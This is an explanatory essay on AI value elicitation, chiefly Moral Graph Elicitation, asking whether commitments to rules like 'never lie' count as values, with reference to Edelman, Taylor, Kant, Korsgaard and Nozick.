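# Whether Rules and Prohibitions Count as Values When People Are Asked What AI Should Value

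## How values are collected for AI, and how a rule gets turned away

Values elicitation is the practice of asking people, by interview or survey, what they care about, so that their answers can guide an AI system. People often answer with a rule, a statement that requires, permits or forbids a kind of act, such as "keep your promises." A rule that forbids, such as "never lie," is a prohibition. Some elicitation methods record these answers unchanged. Others include a follow-up question, on the view that a rule is not itself a value but has one behind it. Whether that view is right depends on whether a commitment to a rule can itself be something a person values.

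The best-documented method for finding the values behind rules is Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE), in which a chatbot interviews people, writes up their values, and asks which values are wiser than others. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, first developed it as Democratic Fine-Tuning and tried it with 500 Americans in 2023. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives the fullest account of it.

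### Why developers ask the public

A small number of company employees, and the contractors they instruct, have mostly decided how chatbots answer questions on which their millions of users disagree. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a grant programme to involve more people. In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), the company argued that decisions about AI behaviour should draw on diverse perspectives and reflect the public interest, and it offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of deciding "what rules AI systems should follow". OpenAI staff later recounted that the company chose the ten teams from almost 1,000 applications. One of the winning teams, Democratic Fine-Tuning, proposed to collect something other than rules.

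In *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, an August 2023 post from the Meaning Alignment Institute, Joe Edelman and Oliver Klingefjord argued that AI models should sometimes push back on their users, as a soldier may refuse to launch a missile or a fund manager may turn down a crooked trade. They thought millions of people would accept a model that disobeys only if those people could see their own values in its conduct and had a part in shaping it. Without a large public process, such a model would look like the work of "a small AI-making elite".

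Public input has to take a form that engineers can use. Klingefjord and colleagues call that form an alignment target, a data structure that can be turned into an objective function, which is the quantity that training is meant to increase. The most common target is a set of comparisons. Paid workers mark the better of two chatbot answers, a second model learns to predict their marks, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. A different target is a "constitution", a short list of written principles by which a model judges its own answers. Anthropic, another AI company, and its collaborators gathered such principles from the public in a project called Collective Constitutional AI, using Pol.is, a website where people submit statements and vote on those of others.

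Klingefjord and colleagues contrast MGE with that project. They re-ran it for comparison, giving participants the original prompt, "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" Statements that had won broad support in the original included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". Klingefjord and colleagues question whether these are all values, because some look like policies, some like goals and some like vague aspirations. Part of their objection is that when two people vote for the same sentence, nobody can tell whether they care about the same thing. That objection fits "The AI should always do the right thing", which is also on the list, better than it fits "The AI should not give advice", which is a clear prohibition.

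### What the method counts as a value

Klingefjord and colleagues define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental", a definition they credit to the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor. In their example, a person choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants a place that is open and that allows for intimacy. Being open is a purely practical criterion, but intimacy counts as a value because it is something the person wants to uphold or cherish in the friendship.

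Under this wording, a rule could count as a value. Someone who decides what to say by asking "would this be a lie?" is applying a criterion to a choice, and may well regard it as something to uphold for its own sake. The definition the method actually uses is narrower.

Klingefjord and colleagues' sharpened definition of a value starts from theories that describe a decision as a series of smaller ones, in which a person keeps or discards options. What people look for along the way indicates how they choose. Klingefjord and colleagues use the term attentional policies for these "criteria that a person pays attention to when making a choice". Someone buying a car has dozens of them, including the price. An attentional policy is constitutive when the person regards paying attention to that thing as part of living well, and not only as a means to the choice at hand. A value is a set of constitutive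 attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

In a talk, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord described three honest people. One notices how a statement feels in his body and whether he can fully endorse it. Another watches for words that a listener might take too strongly, and a third attends to the rigour of the methods behind a claim. All three would say that they value honesty, but they have different values under the sharpened definition. The paper prints each value as a "values card", with a title, a one-line summary and a list of constitutive attentional policies. The third person's card, titled "Epistemic Humility", includes doubts about a claim that come from the limits of its methods. Klingefjord told his audience that they could ignore the title and description, since a model generates those, and that the list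 is what matters.

None of the three cards includes a rule against lying. Neither definition mentions rules or explicitly excludes them. The card format excludes them, because it has room for things a person notices but no separate place for things a person will not do. A defender of the method could reply that "never lie" does fit the format, as a policy of watching for falsehoods in one's own speech.

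### From scenario to vote

An MGE session begins with a scenario, a situation where it is unclear how an AI model should behave. The trial offered three, each a message a user might send to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he ignores his homework for his computer. In the third, a user asks what weapons the January 6th rioters carried. The participant picks one and tells a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

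The chatbot then interviews the participant until it can fill in a card. It usually starts by asking what the person pays attention to when making choices based on the value they seem to be describing. If that doesn't work, it can ask about a time when the person lived by the value, or about someone they admire who embodies it and what that person would attend to. It has a separate question, described below, for people who offer a rule or a slogan. Once the chatbot has a list of attentional policies, it checks that they matter to the person in themselves and not merely as a means to some practical end. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Our Tech* adds that the chatbot double-checks that it is not planting values in people's minds or settling on one that "just sounds good".

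The interview opens with a question about what ChatGPT should do, but the follow-up questions are about the participant's own life. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the best values for a language model may differ from those for a human in the same position. The shift from ChatGPT to the participant could matter especially for rules. A person might want a machine to follow a rule strictly because it lacks the judgement she trusts in herself, and questions about her own past choices would not reveal that.

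Before the participant sees a card, the software looks for an existing one that says the same thing. To match, two cards must pass several tests, one of which is that a person following the list on one card would pay attention to exactly the same things as a person following the list on the other. If there is a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it captures what they care about. Participants can ask for changes to their card until they are satisfied. In the trial, they also looked at a selection of other people's cards and chose those that seemed wise to apply to their scenario.

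In the last task, people compare values and judge which is wiser. A person considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if, having learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B there. This can happen because A clarified what was important about B, or because A balanced B with other important values. Klingefjord and colleagues use this definition so that moral learning can proceed one step at a time, without a universal rule or other final justification.

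Few participants could apply that definition without help, so GPT-4 writes stories. It groups cards that might be more and less wise versions of each other. For each pair, it works out what both are really about, what the character came to see about the earlier value, and how each item on the earlier list changes. In the paper's example, a character who used to care about "Inspiring Discipline" in a child decides that the point was always achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity drives these better than discipline alone, so the character moves to "Igniting Curiosity". Participants read three such stories and say whether the character became wiser, or answer "not sure". When a majority says yes, the software links the earlier card to the later one for that context. A move from curiosity to a healthy family environment would get no link, because Klingefjord and colleagues regard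 that as a shift of focus to a different good.

The stories are the weakest part of the procedure. GPT-4 writes them to make the change of mind look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so a participant who votes yes may be responding to a persuasive story as much as to the two values. The paper acknowledges the risk of model bias and suggests that real changes of mind from participants' own conversations might eventually replace the invented ones.

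The cards and the links together make up the moral graph, which is the alignment target. In the paper's notation the graph is G = (S, C, U, V, E), where S stands for the scenarios, C for the contexts, U for the users who took part, V for the values and E for the links, or edges. The procedure as a whole takes scenarios and users and returns the rest:

MGE: (S, U) → (C, V, E)

PageRank, an algorithm devised to rank web pages by the links that point to them, determines the winning values in each context. If one participant finds value A wiser than value B, and another finds value D wiser than A, the first vote also adds some support for D.

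### Where a rule stops

If a participant says "never lie" at the start of this process, those words will not appear in V at the end. Several features of the design cause this, starting with the opening question. Participants in the Pol.is comparison picked rules for a chatbot, whereas MGE participants are asked to say "what you think should be considered in the response", which invites a consideration rather than an instruction.

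Klingefjord and colleagues write that people are not used to describing their values as attentional policies and usually fall back on "goals, norms, rules or slogans". (A norm is a rule or expectation that a group shares.) They treat this as a difficulty in putting values into words, which the right questions can overcome.

The published strategies have the chatbot respond to a rule or slogan by asking about the good underlying it. The chatbot can ask what the person pays attention to when deciding that the rule is right, and then ask, "What is the 'good thing' that the rule is there to enable?" A person who thinks lying is simply wrong can answer the first question, perhaps by saying that she notices when someone is about to be deceived. She may have no answer to the second, because it assumes that the rule exists for the sake of something else. If she can't answer, the chatbot asks for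 a personal story or asks about a role model. None of these strategies ends with the rule itself on the card.

How the chatbot phrases this to a participant depends on its prompts, the written instructions given to GPT-4. Klingefjord and colleagues leave the interview prompts out of the paper "for brevity" and refer readers to an open-source repository. OpenAI (2023) also lists a folder for the project in the code repository of its grant programme. The paper alone therefore shows what the chatbot may ask about a rule, but not how firmly the prompts told it to press or whether they allowed for a participant who insists on the rule.

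A table in the paper lists principles for judging an answer to the girl considering an abortion, with separate columns for preferences, rules, values in the loose sense, and values as non-instrumental criteria. On the conservative side, the rule is "Follow the word of the religious leader", the loose values are authority and tradition, and the criteria include helping the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. On the progressive side, the entry under rules is "Pro-choice", the loose values are freedom and agency, and the criteria include encouraging her to make her own choice without imposing an agenda. "Pro-choice" is more a political position than a rule, so the column mixes rules with slogans. Only the criteria are noted as coming from real participants, so the rows contrast kinds of principle and don't show how any one person got from a rule to the value behind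 it.

The Institute had told a version of the conservative row as a story in October 2023, when it first published the trial. A participant might advise the girl to "Talk to the local religious leader", which the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* describes as "more of a rule than a value". The Institute looks for the reason behind the advice and guesses that the participant may want the girl to have "wise mentors", people she knows and can turn to for good counsel. The value to record would then be the wish for mentors.

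This works smoothly because the advice is worded as talking to someone for counsel, which a wise aunt can also give. The table's version, "Follow the word of the religious leader", demands obedience to a particular office, so a wise aunt is no substitute. A participant who meant this stricter version might agree that mentors are good and still think the card left out what they meant. The "maybe" in the Institute's account is appropriate, since only the participant could say which version they meant.

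*Part of Being*, a page from a course on writing values cards by hand, excludes norms more bluntly. Its checklist for testing a draft card includes "Make sure it isn't an internalized norm", and another item warns against goals and ways of meeting other people's expectations. This is sensible advice for someone who is honest out of fear of the neighbours, but it also excludes a norm that a person learned as a child, examined as an adult and now holds as her own.

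### What "rejecting a rule" can mean

Critics and defenders of this practice can easily talk past each other, because "rejecting" a rule can mean refusing to accept it as a final answer, replacing it with something else, or denying that the person values it.

Refusing a rule as a final answer just means asking another question. Any good interviewer does this by saying "tell me more" after hearing "never lie", and can still write down "never lie" at the end. MGE clearly refuses rules in this sense, which is hard to object to except that it takes time.

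The process goes further by replacing the rule with a card. The Meaning Alignment Institute writes that its chatbot looks for the value underlying rules and slogans "instead of collecting them", and only cards enter the graph. The participant's original words remain in the conversation record, where an auditor could find them, but a model trained on the graph would learn the card and not the rule. The participant's approval of the card counts for a good deal. But she can agree that it describes something she cares about without agreeing that it may replace her rule, and the approval question does not distinguish the two.

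Denial is the claim that a person does not value the rule itself, only what lies behind it. The Institute's texts come closest to this when they discuss hostile or partisan statements. Its 2023 introduction mentions "bad values" such as "white supremacy", which are not values by its definition, and describes interviewing the person until a relatable motive appears, such as protecting a community. The later report labels both rules and slogans "ideological commitments". The 2024 paper uses a narrower definition, under which a statement is ideological if it aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another. "Never lie" does not do this, so by that definition it is a rule but not ideological.

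Much of this denial follows from how Klingefjord and colleagues define "value". Their definition excludes rules stated as rules, however much a person cares about them. They also allow that people adopt ideologies for different reasons, sometimes out of a value and sometimes under peer pressure, so there may be no value behind a stance. But the Institute needs more than a definition to support its conclusion that disagreement over values is at least partly an illusion, caused by people confusing their values with their ideological commitments. Suppose that two people hold opposed rules, and that both want the girl to have wise mentors. If their commitments to those rules are not values, they agree about values and differ only over how to serve them. Otherwise, they still disagree about values, and the card they share covers only the part on which they agree.

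## The case for asking what lies behind a rule

Edelman, Klingefjord and Lowe base their practice partly on a definition of "value", but they also argue that an AI system that learns only people's rules will handle new situations badly, inherit disputes that people could have settled, and be easier for campaigners to influence. Someone who thinks that a commitment to a rule can itself be a value might still accept these arguments and agree that an interviewer should ask for the reason behind the rule.

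### Cases the rule's author never imagined

People write rules for an AI model with certain situations in mind, but others will use the model in very different ones. The wording of a rule often doesn't settle what the model should do there. The reason for the rule applies more widely, because a model that has learned what the rule protects can check whether that thing is at stake. Developers should therefore record the reason for each rule.

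Klingefjord and colleagues support this with examples. People who become parents or doctors develop values specific to the role, such as a good bedside manner or respect for informed consent, and they don't develop them by applying a simple rule to a new field. AI models will also face situations no human has faced, since a single chatbot can be talking with hundreds of millions of people.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on aligning AI systems and institutions together, makes the most recent version of the argument. Klingefjord and Lowe also worked on it. The paper criticises "values-as-text", the practice of storing values as sentences with no account of what a value is or what justifies it. In its example, a chatbot is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers helps the student pass, refusing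 helps the student learn, and explaining the concepts does some of both. The instruction doesn't settle which of these counts as helpful. Patching the text after each mistake may cause new ones, as when adding "but be safe" leads a model to refuse to give any medical advice.

"Be helpful" fails because it is vague, but a prohibition can be definite. "Never lie" extends fairly easily to new cases, because the model must not assert what it believes to be false, whatever the topic. Another example from the same paper supports the argument better. AI moderators that strictly enforce a ban on slurs end up banning members of minorities who have reclaimed a slur. The rule is precise but the result is still wrong, and seeing why requires some idea of what the ban is for.

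For the moderators, Edelman and colleagues suggest adapting the norm by asking what the people affected could justify to one another, rather than replacing the ban with a list of things to notice. They also count "keeping promises" and "respecting boundaries" as legitimate norms, and think AI systems should represent them along with values such as love and responsibility. In this version, the reason behind a rule helps a model interpret the rule and doesn't have to replace it.

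Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether values cards carry over to new situations. Participants judged a mixture of cards from all three scenarios for the one scenario they had chosen. They selected cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the times they saw one, and cards from other scenarios 38.3% of the time. If the cards were tied to the situations they came from, participants should have selected those from other scenarios less often.

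The tie is striking, but the software chose which cards to show partly by their similarity to the participant's own value, which favours cards that fit, wherever they come from. Participants also couldn't choose among rules from the other scenarios, so the result can't show that reasons carry over better than rules do, and a rule such as "Be honest with the user" might have done just as well.

Someone can also know a reason without knowing what to do. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI models, criticises tests built on Moral Foundations Theory. This psychological theory describes what people tend to find morally important, but not how to weigh those concerns or what they permit in a given situation. The criticism is of tests for AI models, not of MGE, but it applies to any method that records concerns.

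Suppose a model learns that people value honesty because it enables trust, which is one of Edelman and colleagues' examples of a justification. A dying man then asks whether his estranged son has called, and the son has not. A rule against lying would settle how to answer, but the reason behind the rule doesn't determine whether trust or the man's comfort should come first. The moral graph partly solves this problem, because its links rank one value above another in a given context. But the graph covers familiar contexts, and the model would have to extend the ranking to new ones by itself.

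### Opposed rules, shared reasons

Developers also need an alignment target that people with opposed politics can accept. They can't expect consistent behaviour from a target that contains two contradictory rules. But if the people who hold those rules want compatible things, a target based on what they want avoids the contradiction. This argument depends on whether people's reasons conflict less than their rules do.

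The Meaning Alignment Institute illustrates the idea with the World Values Survey, in which 60,000 people around the world say whether they agree with statements such as "We depend too much on science and not enough on faith". The survey doesn't record what ways of living they think faith or science protects. The Institute suggests that a list of those might show much more agreement, though this is a conjecture. It also suggests that the thought behind the slogan "Her body, her choice" may be that people have to live with the decisions they have made, which an opponent of abortion could accept too.

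Klingefjord and colleagues describe several ways a conflict can disappear. One side may have offered a slogan instead of a value, the two values may belong to different contexts, or participants may find a third value that balances the two. When none of this works, MGE does not recommend one value over the other. The paper reports that this happened about 4% of the time.

Of these, only replacing a slogan depends on looking behind what people first said. The Meaning Alignment Institute also reports that Republicans and Democrats did "surface slightly different values" when they talked to the chatbot. Often they agreed only afterwards, when both sides judged some third value wiser than their own. Much of the convergence therefore came from comparing values, and it doesn't show that the opposed rules had the same reasons behind them all along.

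A critic will say that the method gets people to agree by making the question more abstract. The Institute acknowledges that people agree more when asked the "slightly more abstract" question of what a model should take into account, rather than how it should respond. Nearly everyone in a dispute about abortion wants the girl to be well, but agreeing on that doesn't settle the dispute. Defenders can answer that a values card lists specific things to look for, unlike a word such as "freedom". The Institute adds that the links in the graph are meant to lead to more comprehensive values, which cover more of what matters, rather than more general ones.

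That answers the complaint about vagueness. But a card can describe in detail how to deliberate and still leave out the point people disagree on. For example, people may all want the girl to have wise mentors but would send her to different ones. In the transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues publish, a participant approves a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs, but only if the users are Christians. Another person might approve the same card for users of every faith, and the two would seem to agree.

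The Institute also concedes in a footnote that "there is not always an underlying value beneath a rule." In such cases, it says, the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the participant. People who agree on that card would then be agreeing about a different subject. Their agreement could still be useful, because a chatbot that has to answer the girl needs to know how to treat her even while its users disagree about abortion. The argument from convergence is a good reason for developers to collect what lies behind rules, but a weaker reason to think that the disagreement over rules was not real.

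### Slogans, campaigns and practice

People can pick up a rule from a campaign, or from a group they want to belong to. Edelman and colleagues give the examples "Abolish the Police" and "Family Values". Someone who contributes one of these phrases may be showing which side they are on, or using it as shorthand for a worked-out position on public safety or child welfare. A system that stores only the phrase cannot tell which. This makes it vulnerable to lobbying, because anyone who gets enough people to repeat a phrase can add it to the alignment target.

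Attentional policies are supposed to be harder to plant in people's minds. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, only someone who regularly enacts a value becomes familiar with the path of attention that goes with it. Someone who has only picked up the words from a rousing speech won't know the details that come from practice, so an interviewer who asks for those details should be able to filter out borrowed commitments. For this reason, the Meaning Alignment Institute thinks a marketing campaign for a slogan or a new social norm is unlikely to affect the graph.

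Edelman (2021) explains in an early draft why practice should matter so much. Someone can pass on a narrow reason, such as "speak carefully or the boss will fire you", in a sentence. Broad reasons for living a certain way consist of many small observations, which people usually collect by living that way. He therefore thinks wisdom about life comes mostly from experience, not books.

Klingefjord and colleagues say only that their values are "somewhat more difficult to fabricate", and they limit this claim to well-meaning people who have adopted a slogan on an issue they haven't thought much about. Malicious participants would require other measures. The trial did not test the claim by exposing participants to a campaign and measuring how many cards it changed. The interviewer's question about role models also weakens the premise, because a participant can answer it without having practised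 the value.

People also learn constraints by practising them, which is the larger difficulty. *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021) describes how to check whether a person really has an attentional policy. The interviewer asks about recent occasions and the options the person considered. Someone with a policy of being vulnerable should be able to name several chances to be vulnerable, some taken and some not, and should know when the policy stops applying. Edelman, for example, says he does not try to be vulnerable when he gives directions to a stranger.

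"Never lie" can pass the same check. A woman who has lived by this rule for years can recall the flattering reference she declined to write and the excuse she didn't make to her sister. She will have views on whether the rule forbids surprise parties, bluffing at cards or keeping silent. Someone who adopted it last week because it sounded good will have little to say about any of these. The check separates practised commitments from borrowed ones, for rules as well as for ways of attending. It justifies questioning people who offer a rule, but not dropping the rule when they answer well.

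### Policies adopted as a means and policies adopted as part of a good life

The filter in MGE grew out of a theory that Edelman first developed as an alternative to revealed preference, the practice in economics and product design of treating people's choices as evidence of what benefits them. People choose things under pressure, from poor options or out of habit, so their choices can be a bad guide to what they care about.

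Edelman looks at what a person pays attention to before making a choice. A man who makes a witty remark to colleagues has already decided, perhaps without noticing, to look for witty things to say, which leaves him less attention for finding kind or precise ones. Edelman thinks this earlier choice reveals more about the man than the remark does. In an older essay, Edelman distinguishes values from plans, which are about particular actions, and goals, which are about outcomes. A value guides a person who is improvising by helping her notice opportunities as they come up.

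Some attentional policies are only means to an end. Edelman gives three examples:

- A driver watches the road because he doesn't want to crash.
- An employee chooses his words carefully because his boss fires people who speak imprecisely.
- A man opens up to a friend about a struggle, finds that the friendship becomes closer and conversation easier, and decides to be more honest with his friends.

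The driver and the employee make what Edelman calls an instrumental judgement, in which they weigh the expected benefits and drawbacks. The honest friend makes a constitutive judgement. He notices benefits too, but he takes them as evidence that honesty is part of what a good friendship is. He asks himself whether friendship without honesty is impossible or in some way lesser. Edelman adds that such judgements save effort, because someone who has decided that honesty belongs in friendship needn't work out the benefits each time.

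He proposes several questions for distinguishing the two, and says that in his experience the answers almost always agree. The last column of the table applies them to a case he doesn't discuss, a woman who refuses to lie simply because she thinks lying is wrong.

| Question | Answer that suggests a means | Answer that suggests part of a good life | The woman who refuses to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
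| Why is this wise here? | A few reasons, all pointing to one result | Many loose reasons, with more to discover | One reason, and no result |
| Would you stop if the benefits disappeared? | Yes, and feel better off | No | No |
| Would you gladly have a clone do it for you? | Yes | No | No, since she would still have to speak for herself |
| Where is your attention while you do it? | Partly on whether it is working | On the activity itself | On whether what she says is true |

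Her answers to the last three questions place her commitment among the things that are part of a good life. Only the question about reasons gives an unclear result, because she gives a single reason, which fits neither of the patterns Edelman describes. Edelman pictures the reasons for a mere means as a chain, in which each step leads to the next, and the reasons for a source of meaning as a star, with benefits pointing in all directions.

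The requirement that a value be a policy of attention is what excludes "never lie", not the other half of the definition, which distinguishes instrumental from constitutive judgements. Edelman separates attentional policies, such as looking for kind words when giving feedback, from ordinary policies, such as taking out the trash on Tuesdays. An ordinary policy is something a person does regularly without weighing costs and benefits each time. That describes "never lie" quite well, so under this definition a moral conviction is the same kind of policy as taking out the trash.

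Edelman collects only policies of attention because they are precise, vary from person to person, and have survived competition for a scarce resource. He argues that "Be honest" is too vague to tell anyone what to look for. Edelman and colleagues defend this kind of restriction by comparing it to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence without deciding what people may say. The comparison is fair as long as everyone can say what they mean within the grammar. But a person whose deepest commitment is a prohibition may be unable to express it in this format, which would then limit the content of her answer as well as its form.

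### Sources of meaning and visions for other people

Edelman's theory also sets aside a large class of things people call values. In Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Two Things Oft Called Values*, an early draft of a textbook chapter, he separates "social visions" from "meaning nuggets". A social vision is an idea of what is right for everyone or for a group, such as how a father should behave. A meaning nugget is something that feels right and meaningful to the person doing it, such as being vulnerable with friends. He expects a politics of meaning nuggets to produce fewer arguments. People who would never use a partisan slogan like "Make America Great Again" may still listen to a speaker who says that small-town community is meaningful to her and is disappearing.

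Edelman later classes political causes and standards of conformity, such as masculine and feminine dress codes, with social visions. He excludes these standards whether a person presses them on others or tries to meet them herself. He explains in a footnote that someone who tries to be feminine merely to conform to a vision, or to spread one, has adopted the policy as a means.

The textbook draft uses a character called Andrew to show how hard it can be to hear the difference. Andrew believes that dishonesty is undermining democracy, so he denounces lies, tries to set an example, and discovers along the way that honesty changes his relationships and his mood. Before long he values honesty for what it brings to his own life, and the threat to democracy is no longer a strong reason for it. He might have said "people should be honest" at both stages, so an interviewer who wrote that down and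 asked nothing further would miss the change. This is perhaps the best reason in Edelman's work for asking what lies behind a rule.

It works less well for someone who holds the two together. A person who thinks lying is wrong usually finds honesty meaningful in her own life and also believes that other people shouldn't lie. Edelman's word "merely" allows for her case, since she isn't honest just to spread a vision. But a values card would still record only what she attends to when she speaks, and leave out her belief that other people shouldn't lie.

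That loss hardly matters for Edelman's original purpose. He was writing about product design, recommender systems and measures of welfare, where the question is what makes a user's own life go well. A chatbot is different because it also acts towards people. When a developer asks the public how a chatbot should behave, it is asking how someone or something else should act, and her belief that others must not lie directly answers that question.

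### What Edelman takes from Taylor, and an older claim in psychology

Edelman takes the idea that people stand back from their own desires and judge them largely from Taylor. Edelman cites Taylor's 1977 essay *What Is Human Agency?* for the part that constitutive judgements play in higher-order desires. These are desires about one's own desires, as when a smoker wishes he didn't want a cigarette. Taylor distinguishes between picking whichever option a person wants more and judging one desire worthier than another. Klingefjord and colleagues describe the resulting view as treating values as a language for evaluating options, so that one can seem noble and another mundane.

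In an endnote, Values-Based Data Science & Design presents Edelman's policies as a translation of Taylor's "strong evaluative terms" into action. Taylor describes a person judging an option to be honest or cowardly, while Edelman describes her looking for honest things to say. This makes Taylor's idea much easier to use in an interview, because people can report what they look for.

However, the translation loses some of Taylor's meaning, because his language is used to condemn as well as praise. Klingefjord and colleagues keep both uses when they define a meaningful choice as one whose options can be "virtuous and vicious" or "noble or base". A woman who is tempted to lie but refuses because lying is base is judging her own desire in the way Taylor describes. A list of things to look for suits what attracts her better than what she rules out. Edelman's account of constitutive judgements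 also leans towards what attracts a person, since it starts from the benefits she notices.

Some psychologists placed values above rules long before anyone interviewed the public about AI. Solomon Asch argued that values should not be confused with desires, habits, preferences, goals or rules, because values are the standards by which people judge all of these. Later psychologists made a similar argument about driving. Drivers follow rules about lanes and signals, and people appeal to safety, freedom or justice when they revise those rules. Any rules about when to change the rules would need to be justified in the same way. This supports Edelman, Klingefjord and Lowe in treating a rule as the start of a conversation about the values behind it.

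Not all psychologists agree, though. Moral psychologists often speak of broad motives "like purity or rule-following", as Klingefjord and colleagues observe, and this usage makes following rules one of the things people value. Klingefjord and colleagues reject it as too vague to guide a model.

Even the psychologists who rank values above rules only partly support the interview method. In the driving example, they locate values in the relations among drivers, vehicles and roads rather than in individuals, so one driver's account of what she finds meaningful wouldn't settle what the traffic rules are for. They also hold that values impose obligations. Drivers have to watch the road, for example, because otherwise nobody could drive safely or freely. Edelman uses watching the road as an example of an instrumental policy, which his interviewer would leave out.

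## The case that commitment to a constraint is itself a value

Someone can accept every argument for asking about the reason behind a rule and still object to what MGE does with the rule afterwards. On this view, some people value the rule itself, and the method's own definition of a value already covers them. The objection runs:

1. Some people use "would this be a lie?" as a criterion when they choose what to say, and refuse to say whatever fails it.
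2. They don't use this criterion merely as a means to something else.
3. They regard keeping to it as part of living well.
4. MGE counts as values the criteria that people attend to when they choose, provided that the criteria are not merely instrumental and that people regard attending to them as part of living well.
5. So for these people, the commitment not to lie is a value in MGE's own sense.
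6. So MGE is inconsistent when it treats "never lie" as something other than a value and goes looking for the value elsewhere.

This argument draws on moral philosophers, not on published critics of MGE. The philosophers were writing about people rather than AI systems, but they are useful here because they describe in detail what it is like to hold such a commitment.

Ordinary participants hold such commitments too. In the transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues publish, the participant who approves her card only for Christian users does so because she thinks encouraging Muslims or Buddhists in their faiths would be a lie. She still refuses after the chatbot points out that each user's beliefs deserve respect. She never claims that lying is always wrong, but here, that it would be a lie is reason enough for her to rule it out.

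### Kant and the murderer at the door

The classic statement of an unconditional ban on lying came out of a dispute. In 1797 the political writer Benjamin Constant argued that society would be impossible if people had to tell the truth unconditionally. He cited "a German philosopher" who thought it a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether the friend he is hunting is in our house. Constant held that we owe the truth only to people with a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others.

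Immanuel Kant took the remark to be about him and replied in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797). He argued that a person who cannot avoid answering yes or no owes everyone a truthful answer, however much harm follows for her or for others. He distinguished harming someone from wronging him, so a host who tells the truth may harm her friend by accident without wronging him. In Kant's view, lying is wrong even if nobody suffers, and the liar must also answer for whatever follows. If the friend has slipped out unnoticed and the lie sends the murderer into his path, the host may justly be accused of causing his death.

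Near the end of the essay, Kant imagines a man who is asked whether he intends to speak the truth. If the man isn't indignant at the question and first wants to consider possible exceptions, Kant regards him as already a potential liar. On this view, being willing to weigh the benefits of honesty each time shows that he isn't committed to it, even if he always decides to be honest.

It is less clear that Kant valued truthfulness for its own sake. His stated reason in the essay is that lies make declarations in general less credible, so that rights based on contracts lose their force. An MGE interviewer who asked what good underlies the rule could conclude from this that it exists to protect contracts. But Kant also holds that a lie can violate the principle of justice even when it wrongs no particular person, and he allows no exception for such a lie. This is hard to reconcile with a purely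 instrumental reading.

The essay is also a doubtful guide to Kant's ethics. *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) classifies it as a work in the philosophy of law and calls its argument about contracts "woefully inadequate". According to the book, Johann David Michaelis had made the same argument in Göttingen in 1750, and Kant revived it so that he would have a reply to Constant.

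Kant's late ethical writings are better evidence. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he classes lying as a violation of a duty to oneself. He adds that arguing from the harm lies do to others establishes a different duty, benevolence, rather than truthfulness. On his view, someone who is asked what good the rule against lying enables and names a benefit has not explained the rule.

### An ideal of how to deal with other people

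Few readers share Kant's conclusion about the murderer, and many think he was just insisting on a point of logic. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, explains his conclusion more sympathetically. She tests the lie against two versions of Kant's categorical imperative, the supreme moral principle from which he thought all duties followed.

The Formula of Universal Law forbids acting on a principle that could not work if everyone acted on it. False promises fail this test, because if everyone in need of cash made them, nobody would lend. But the lie to the murderer passes. Even if everyone lied to murderers, he would still believe the answer to his question, because he assumes that the person at the door doesn't know who he is. Korsgaard writes that his own deception has put him in "a morally unprotected position."

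The Formula of Humanity tells people to treat others always as ends and never merely as means. Korsgaard interprets this as a test of whether the other person could possibly agree to what is being done. She asks us to imagine a lender who knows that the borrower's promise to repay is false but hands over the money anyway. The lender has either made a gift or pretended to accept the promise, because nobody can accept a promise as genuine while knowing it is false. A lie works only if the listener doesn't know it is a lie, so no listener can agree to it, and the formula rules out every lie.

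On this account, a liar treats the listener's reason like a machine and looks for the lever that will produce the response the liar wants. Korsgaard concludes that Kant's strictness comes from "an attractive ideal of human relations," in which people give one another the facts and let each person decide.

Alexander Pruss disputes half of this reading, arguing in *Kantian Maxims and Lying* that the Formula of Universal Law also commits Kant to forbidding the lie. But he and Korsgaard both accept that the Formula of Humanity forbids lying, and the objection to MGE relies on the ideal that Korsgaard finds in that formula.

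This ideal shows how keeping a prohibition can be part of living well. For someone who holds it, refusing to lie is part of dealing with people in this way, rather than a means to good relationships. To use Edelman's example of the honest friend, friendship would be worth less without that refusal.

The claim needs a limit, though, because "living well" can mean either having a life that goes well for the person who lives it or living as one should. A man who keeps a promise grimly, and thinks his life is worse for it, lives well only in the second sense. Klingefjord and colleagues seem to intend a broad meaning, since they describe the choices in which values matter as ones that people see as bearing on their "character or identity." On that reading, the man's commitment counts as a value. On a narrower reading, the objection covers only people who embrace their constraint as an ideal, not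 those who feel it as a burden.

### A limit on choices, and reasons to set reasons aside

A values card could list falsehoods among the things a person watches for, treating "would this be a lie?" like any other criterion. But the card would leave out how she uses that criterion, which two philosophers described fairly precisely in the 1970s.

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), distinguished between treating a right as a goal and treating it as a side constraint. Someone whose goal is that rights be respected will violate one right to prevent more violations elsewhere, a position Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights". In his example, a mob enraged by a crime will kill people and burn part of a town unless an official punishes a man he knows is innocent. An official whose goal is to minimise violations has a reason to punish the man, but one who accepts a side constraint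 does not, because the constraint limits what he may do in pursuit of any goal, including that one.

The same difference applies to lying. Let A be the set of things a person could do, and let N(a) be the total number of lies everyone will tell if she does a.

Goal: choose the a in A with the smallest N(a).

Constraint: remove from A every option in which she lies, then choose the best of what remains.

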